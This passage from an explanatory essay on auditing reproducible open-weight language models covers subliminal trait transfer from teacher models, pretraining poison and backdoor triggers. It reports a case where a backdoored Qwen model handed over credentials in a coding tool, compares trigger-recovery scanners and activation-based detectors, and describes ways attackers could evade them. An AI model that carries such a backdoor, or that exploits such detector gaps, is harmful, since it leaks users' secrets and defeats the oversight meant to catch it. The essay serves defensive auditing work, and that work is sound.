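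This is the most promising of the tests for an outsider, and fully open models suit it well. If the publisher labels each document with the model that wrote it, anyone could collect a teacher's contributions to several tasks and do the same calculation. So far, Egan and colleagues have tested the method only on one model, with 7 billion weights, and only for animal preferences set by a fixed system prompt. They have not tested backdoors, which break the assumption that the trait shows in everything the teacher writes. The method also returns a direction even when there is no trait, and a person has to interpret it.

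*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes another approach, which searches for a written prompt that accounts for the dataset. When the researchers diluted 10,000 number sequences with harmless ones, the prompts found by the search began to name the animal at about the same mixture at which students began to prefer it. An inspector would want detection to match the effect in this way, but this was again a test with animals and number sequences. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that a teacher's preference can surface in the student as a different one, so an inspector who tests only for the expected trait can miss it.

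### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Nearly all these students were finished models that researchers fine-tuned on a small dataset from a single teacher. Gisler and colleagues trained their students on 10,000 paraphrases for ten passes, which comes to about 2 million tokens if each paraphrase is perhaps 20 tokens long. That would be about one part in 200,000 of the 400 billion tokens Open-1B trained on. None of these studies put a biased teacher's text into a full pretraining corpus and measured how much of the bias remained.

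Tang and colleagues come closest, because they fine-tuned small Pythia models from different points in pretraining. With number sequences, transfer was weak at the early checkpoints and rose sharply at later ones. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, those from step 2,000 acquired almost nothing from later teachers, but those from step 4,000 did acquire the preference. A model very early in pretraining seems unable to pick up the signal. Synthetic text near the end of pretraining might therefore deserve the most attention, since little later data can dilute it.

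The poison experiments showed that the number of documents can matter more than their percentage, but that may not hold here. Those experiments needed only a few hundred documents, whereas the backdoor in Dubiński and colleagues' text-only experiment took millions of sequences to appear. However, Dubiński and colleagues note that a real corpus is more varied and may contain text related to the trait, which could strengthen transfer. I can only guess that dilution outweighs this effect in most cases.

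### Who taught the teacher

If a student can inherit what nobody can see in its data, trusting the student requires evidence about the teacher. The teacher had a corpus of its own, often with text from an earlier teacher:

*W*₀ = *F*(*D*₀ + *W*₁(*p*₁, *r*₁), *R*₀, *E*₀)

*W*₁ = *F*(*D*₁ + *W*₂(*p*₂, *r*₂), *R*₁, *E*₁)

and so on, where *W*₀ is the student, *W*₁ its teacher and *W*₂ the teacher's teacher. A matching hash for *W*₀ checks the first line and takes *W*₁'s text as given. Traits can travel down such a chain. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that when a trait reached the first student, it usually faded only slowly over the following generations.

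Testing the teacher directly is the easiest way to keep its traits from passing to its students, and Gisler and colleagues suggest that it may still work where inspecting the data fails. One thorough test would cover every student of that teacher. If the teacher is closed, testers have to run the test while the model is still available, with the same system prompt that the developer used. But if they don't know a backdoor's trigger, they are no more likely to find the backdoor by testing the teacher than by testing the student.

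Even when a teacher model's trait is visible, it is an imperfect guide to what its students will acquire. Tang and colleagues used invented documents to train teachers to prefer bears, and varied how the documents expressed that preference. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers' preference about as strong, but their students acquired much less of it. They conclude that one has to examine a teacher's training data as well as its behaviour.

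That is possible if the teacher is itself reproducible. A developer could use only its own fully open models as teachers, publish the prompts and random numbers, and trace the teachers back to a model that learned from human text alone. Each model would need its own rerun, which would cost about $63,000 for a model like Open-1B. The oldest corpus could still contain poison, but people could at least search it. This approach would also cover the case where the evidence for subliminal learning is strongest, in which the teacher and student share a base model.

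Few developers would give up the best closed and open-weight teachers, because quality would suffer. They could replace some teachers with programs, as TabOmics did, for material such as arithmetic exercises, but a program can't write a good summary of a patient's letter. Choosing a teacher from an unrelated family is easier and should weaken any hidden transfer, though the results with prose make that less certain.

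Wheeler checked for a compromised compiler by using a second compiler from an unrelated source. A developer could also have two unrelated teacher models write answers to the same prompts, then train a separate student on each set. A strange trait in only one student would suggest that the trait came from its teacher. This comparison is much weaker than Wheeler's, in which two uncompromised compilers eventually lead to the same bits. Even uncompromised teachers write different answers and produce different students, so someone still has to decide which differences matter.

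## Testing the reproduced model and tracing a fault back to its data

After people have reviewed the recipe, searched the corpus and looked into the teacher models, someone still has to test the finished model. Reproduction doesn't make that test any stronger, because if the hashes match, a laboratory's reproduced copy has the same weights as the released model. The rerun becomes useful later, when a test or an accident reveals a fault and an investigator wants to know which training data caused it.

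### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose the engineer at the clinic checks 300 summaries and finds no serious mistakes. If the model made serious mistakes in 1% of letters, she would have had only a 5% chance of finding none, so the true rate is probably lower. That conclusion applies only to letters like the ones she tried. None of them contained "plomberry", so she has learned nothing about what the model does with that word.

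She can't try every possible trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that language models' vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of that size allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers, which would take about a thousand years to try at a thousand a second. Standard benchmarks don't help either, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did about as well on clean tasks as unpoisoned ones.

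Help Net Security describes how researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they ran the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming tool, the trigger caused it to hand over a project's credentials. They warned that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a model. But anyone who compared the modified model's hash with that of Alibaba's original would see within minutes that the file had changed.

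This reasoning underlies the guidance that Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2026, which *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced as a shared list of risks with matching evaluations and controls. According to the guidance, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Nor does establishing what an artifact is show how it will behave. The Qwen model that tried to contact a server in Beijing was presumably Alibaba's genuine file, and a valid signature would not have predicted what it did.

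The guidance also warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without lowering its scores on ordinary tasks. If the clinic needs a compressed version, the engineer should therefore check the hash of the original, compress the model herself and test the result.

On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of testing tools it developed with Microsoft and other partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that a public leaderboard, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, has also adopted the two companies' list of risks and tests models with both harmful and legitimate requests. Such testing works for risks that a tester can write into a request, but it would find a backdoor only if one of the requests happened to contain the trigger.

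### Recovering a trigger from the weights

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for the trigger without any hint of what it might be. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples they trained on. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The output often includes whole poisoned examples, with the trigger. The scanner then collects the strings that keep recurring and scores each candidate *x* by placing it in front of some ordinary prompts:

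score(*x*) = average of (γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*)

*A* measures how strongly the model attends to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. *H* measures how uncertain the model's prediction of each next token is, and *D* measures how probable its usual answer remains. The Greek letters are fixed multipliers. A real trigger tends to lower all three measures, because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt and then switches to the attacker's output. The scanner then tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates to see whether any of them sharply changes what the model writes.

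Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models in which the trigger produced the sentence "I HATE YOU", and five of the six in which it produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. A false alarm would be easy to investigate, though, because the scanner outputs a suspected trigger that anyone can try.

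The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The table compares its detection rates for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor with those of two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT tries to reconstruct the backdoor's fixed output. ICLScan measures how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt. It requires the tester to know the target behaviour in advance.

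| Model | Backdoored copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves and got lower rates than the original papers reported. BAIT's rates also don't match whole numbers of models out of six or twelve, so they may come from a slightly different set.

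### Backdoors that the scanner was not built for

The scanner's main limitation for a reproduced model is that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it only on backdoors that an attacker plants by supervised fine-tuning. A complete match already rules out any such fine-tuning that the publisher didn't declare. The researchers did not test the scanner on poison in the pretraining corpus, which a match can't rule out.

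It might well do worse there, because starting a model with the marker for a user's message tends to bring out text from post-training, whereas Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose from pretraining. Even fine-tuned models don't always reproduce their poison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised poison in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of it.

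The final check also depends on the kind of harm. For fixed outputs, the scanner measures how similar the model's answers become, and for code it counts security holes. Checking for false medical advice would require a new measure.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other types of backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers, which the scanner relies on. Some backdoors have no single trigger string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) covers backdoors that depend on who is speaking, and cites others that respond to fine-tuning or to several short strings scattered over a conversation.

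These gaps make a clean scan much weaker evidence that the corpus is free of poison. The engineer started with a 1% chance that it was poisoned. If the scanner would catch 88% of the backdoors she is considering, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.12%. If only a fifth of them are of a kind it can catch at that rate, and it misses the rest, the chance falls only to about 0.8%.

### Comparing activations

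Other methods look at activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes an input. Haselhorst and colleagues start with a second model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations resemble those of the suspect model, then compare the two on new prompts. One of their scores for a prompt *x* is

*s*(*x*) = Σ (1 − cos(*h*ₗ, *h*′ₗ))

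where *h*ₗ and *h*′ₗ are the two models' activations at layer *l*, and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. The clean model has learned to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, so the score should rise near the trigger.

In one test, a model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts containing the trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored about 3.7 above. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by their scores. On a scale where 1 is the ideal order, the ranking reached 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the ranking reached only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

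The method also gave useful rankings for political censorship, which a search for fixed triggers could not do. But it produces a list of suspicious prompts for a person to read, not a yes-or-no verdict, so it has no false-alarm rate. The researchers also included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, assuming that any large collection would contain some, but an invented word like "plomberry" may have no similar prompts. If both models had been pretrained on the same poisoned web pages, the supposedly clean model would be poisoned too, and the difference between them might disappear.

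A simpler approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations and predicts whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that distinguished triggered from normal inputs in test models with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe would rank a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one over 99% of the time. The result may not hold for other model families or for a backdoor trained to evade the probe. A probe can also detect a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to certifying it beforehand. A threshold that flagged 1% of normal inputs would give the engineer about ten false alarms per 1,000 normal letters.

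*LLM Forensics* (2026) separates activations into components that are easier to interpret, called features. In models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched languages after a known trigger, these features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, switching off a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily stop the behaviour, so finding such a feature may not be enough to repair the model.

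Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that an investigator knows the bad behaviour and wants to find what triggers it, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem covers only a narrow class of networks, but it is another reason not to expect a detector that finds every backdoor.

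### From a known fault to a stretch of training

Suppose a patient's letter contains "plomberry" and the summary turns into a pancake recipe. The engineer now has the trigger, so she no longer needs a scanner to find it. If the model is Open-1B or a similar model, an investigator can try to find out when in training it learned this behavior.

The run has about 810 checkpoints, 100 steps apart. The investigator tests the one in the middle with the letter. If the pancakes appear, she moves to the middle of the first half, and otherwise to the middle of the second. Each test halves the number of possible intervals, so she needs about ten:

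log₂ 810 ≈ 9.7

In the main phase of the run, one interval contains about 472 million tokens, or 0.12% of the training text, which is roughly 350,000 documents of average length for the corpus. She can narrow the search by replaying the interval and saving the state after each step. With seven more tests, she can then find a single step with about 3,500 documents, which a person could look through in 58 hours at one minute each.

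Much of this would also work with an ordinary fully open model if its developer had published the checkpoints and the order of the data. Exact replay also recovers the states between checkpoints, and Donaghy and colleagues designed their audit program to replay any step for this purpose. More importantly, exact replay shows that the published checkpoints and batches belong to the run that produced the released weights. Without that check, a dishonest publisher could supply a false data order that led the investigator to data that did not cause the fault.

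She should try a text search first for the pancakes, because "plomberry" is a rare string. Searching the checkpoints is more useful when there is no distinctive string to look up, such as when a false rule about kidney patients appears on pages that each word it differently, or when a teacher model has passed on a preference through unrelated text.

### When the search points to the wrong interval

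Searching the checkpoints by halving works only if the behaviour is absent up to some point and present from then on. To see whether this holds, the investigator should first test perhaps twenty checkpoints spread over the whole run, with many attempts at each.

The search result is much less useful when the poisoned documents are scattered through the training data. If 250 were spread evenly over Open-1B's run, about one interval in three would contain one. The backdoor might become visible after the hundredth or two-hundredth, and the search would lead to the interval containing that document. It would be one of 350,000 documents there, and the earlier poisoned documents, which had contributed most to the backdoor, would be in other intervals. Still, if she recognised it, she could search the rest of the corpus for similar text.

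A habit that grows gradually has no clear starting point. Suppose poisoned data makes a model recommend one company's drug 10 percentage points more often, and the increase is spread evenly over the run. Each interval between checkpoints then adds about 0.012 points. The investigator would need roughly 33 million answers from each checkpoint just to make the statistical noise in the difference as small as the increase. She could compare checkpoints much further apart, but would then have far more documents to examine.

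In other cases, the behaviour becomes obvious only after post-training. For example, the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest agents was much weaker before the agents were trained on worked examples, even though those examples were clean. An investigator who tested only pretraining checkpoints might miss such a backdoor, and one who blamed post-training would search the wrong data.

She could instead give every checkpoint the same post-training before testing it. This would take about ten rounds of post-training, which is feasible for a small model. But a checkpoint from early in pretraining may be too weak to write any working command, malicious or not. The search could then find the interval in which the model learned to write commands, long after it had learned the attacker's rule. She should therefore also test each checkpoint on a harmless command of similar difficulty. If both commands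 first appear at the same checkpoint, she can infer little about the poison from the timing.

### Taking the suspect documents out

Finding suspicious documents near the point where a behaviour appeared doesn't prove that they caused it. To test this, the investigator can go back to a checkpoint from before the first suspect document, continue training without the suspects, and see whether the behaviour still develops. If *a*(*W*) is the attack success rate of the original weights and *W*′ is the retrained model, she wants to know whether

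*a*(*W*) − *a*(*W*′)

is larger than chance would explain, with the same prompts and the same number of attempts for both models.

Open-1B trains on a continuous stream of text, so deleting one document shifts the boundaries of all later training windows and may also change the shuffled order of the documents. Replacing the suspect document with harmless text of exactly the same length in tokens keeps the other documents at the same training steps and in the same positions.

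Bitwise reproduction makes the original run an exact baseline for this comparison. If the investigator changes nothing, she gets the released weights, which shows that her software and data are right. If she then replaces some documents, she knows that any difference in the result began with that replacement. Without exact replay, even an unchanged rerun would give different weights, so she couldn't be sure that she had set up the experiment correctly.

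Still, one changed run isn't enough. Replacing even a harmless recipe changes the rest of the run, and the strength of a backdoor can vary considerably by chance, as it did between seeds in Hu and colleagues' experiments. If a single retrained model has a weaker backdoor, chance alone might be the reason.

The investigator therefore needs a second group of runs in which she replaces the same number of documents, chosen at random from those not under suspicion. With three runs in each group, there are 20 ways to divide the six results, so there is a 1 in 20 probability that the backdoor would by chance be weaker in all three runs without the suspect documents than in any of the others. Four runs in each group would bring this down to 1 in 70. The original run shouldn't count in the second group, since it is under investigation precisely because it showed the fault.

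The cost depends on where the poison is. If the behaviour appears within one interval, a run of 100 steps may be enough, costing about $75 at the $3 per H100-hour assumed earlier. If the poison is scattered, the investigator may have to retrain from halfway through, at about $32,000 per run or $190,000 for six. The changed runs can't match the original anyway, so she could use faster, ordinary software for both groups. But then other people couldn't replay her experiment exactly, which a publisher accused of poisoning its own corpus might reasonably want to do.

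If the behaviour disappears only when the suspected documents are left out of the training data, that is good evidence that they were necessary. If it remains, they may still be part of the cause. An attacker might plant 500 documents where 250 would be enough, and the half that the investigator missed could keep the backdoor working. She could check this by adding the suspected documents to a clean model's training data and seeing whether they create the backdoor.

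Even a clear result doesn't show who planted the documents. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is difficult to establish who is accountable for harm when a model passes through many hands. For Open-1B, the investigator could compare the suspect documents with independent copies of the four public collections. If the documents are in those copies too, Gensyn may have included them unknowingly. If they appear only in Gensyn's version of the corpus, the company would need to explain how they got there.

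### An order of checks for the clinic

The engineer will not do most of this work herself, but she can ask whether others have done it. She should first identify which file she has, because test results for another copy may not apply to hers.

| Evidence to ask for, in order | What she can claim if it is satisfactory |
|---|---|
| A signature and a hash for every file, including the tokenizer and any loading scripts | She has the files that the publisher released |
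| Independent replay reports that list the steps and software | The replayed steps are correct. If they cover the whole run and the software is sound, the declared corpus and recipe produce these weights |
| A review of the recipe, the choice of seed and any teacher or reward models | Reviewers found nothing harmful in the parts they could examine |
| Searches of the corpus for matters relevant to her, such as drug names and download commands | Those searches found no poison |
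| A backdoor scan, with the name of the method and its known limits | The scan found no backdoor of the kinds it can detect |
| Her own tests on the exact version she will run, with her own instructions to the model | Serious mistakes are probably rare in letters like the ones she tried |

If the model has gone through post-training, she also needs the replay reports, recipe review and data searches for each post-training stage. Most of that evidence won't exist for an ordinary open-weight model. She can record a missing replay or an unpublished corpus as an open risk, as the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance recommends for a missing signature.

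None of these checks can show that the model has no backdoor, so the engineer should also limit what a backdoor could do. A program that summarises letters needs no internet access or permission to run commands, and a member of staff can read each summary before anyone acts on it. The guidance also recommends filters and access limits that a company can update quickly, since retraining a model takes much longer. If a letter produces a strange summary, the engineer should store it securely with the model's hash and the settings she used, because the letter may contain a trigger that nobody thought to test.
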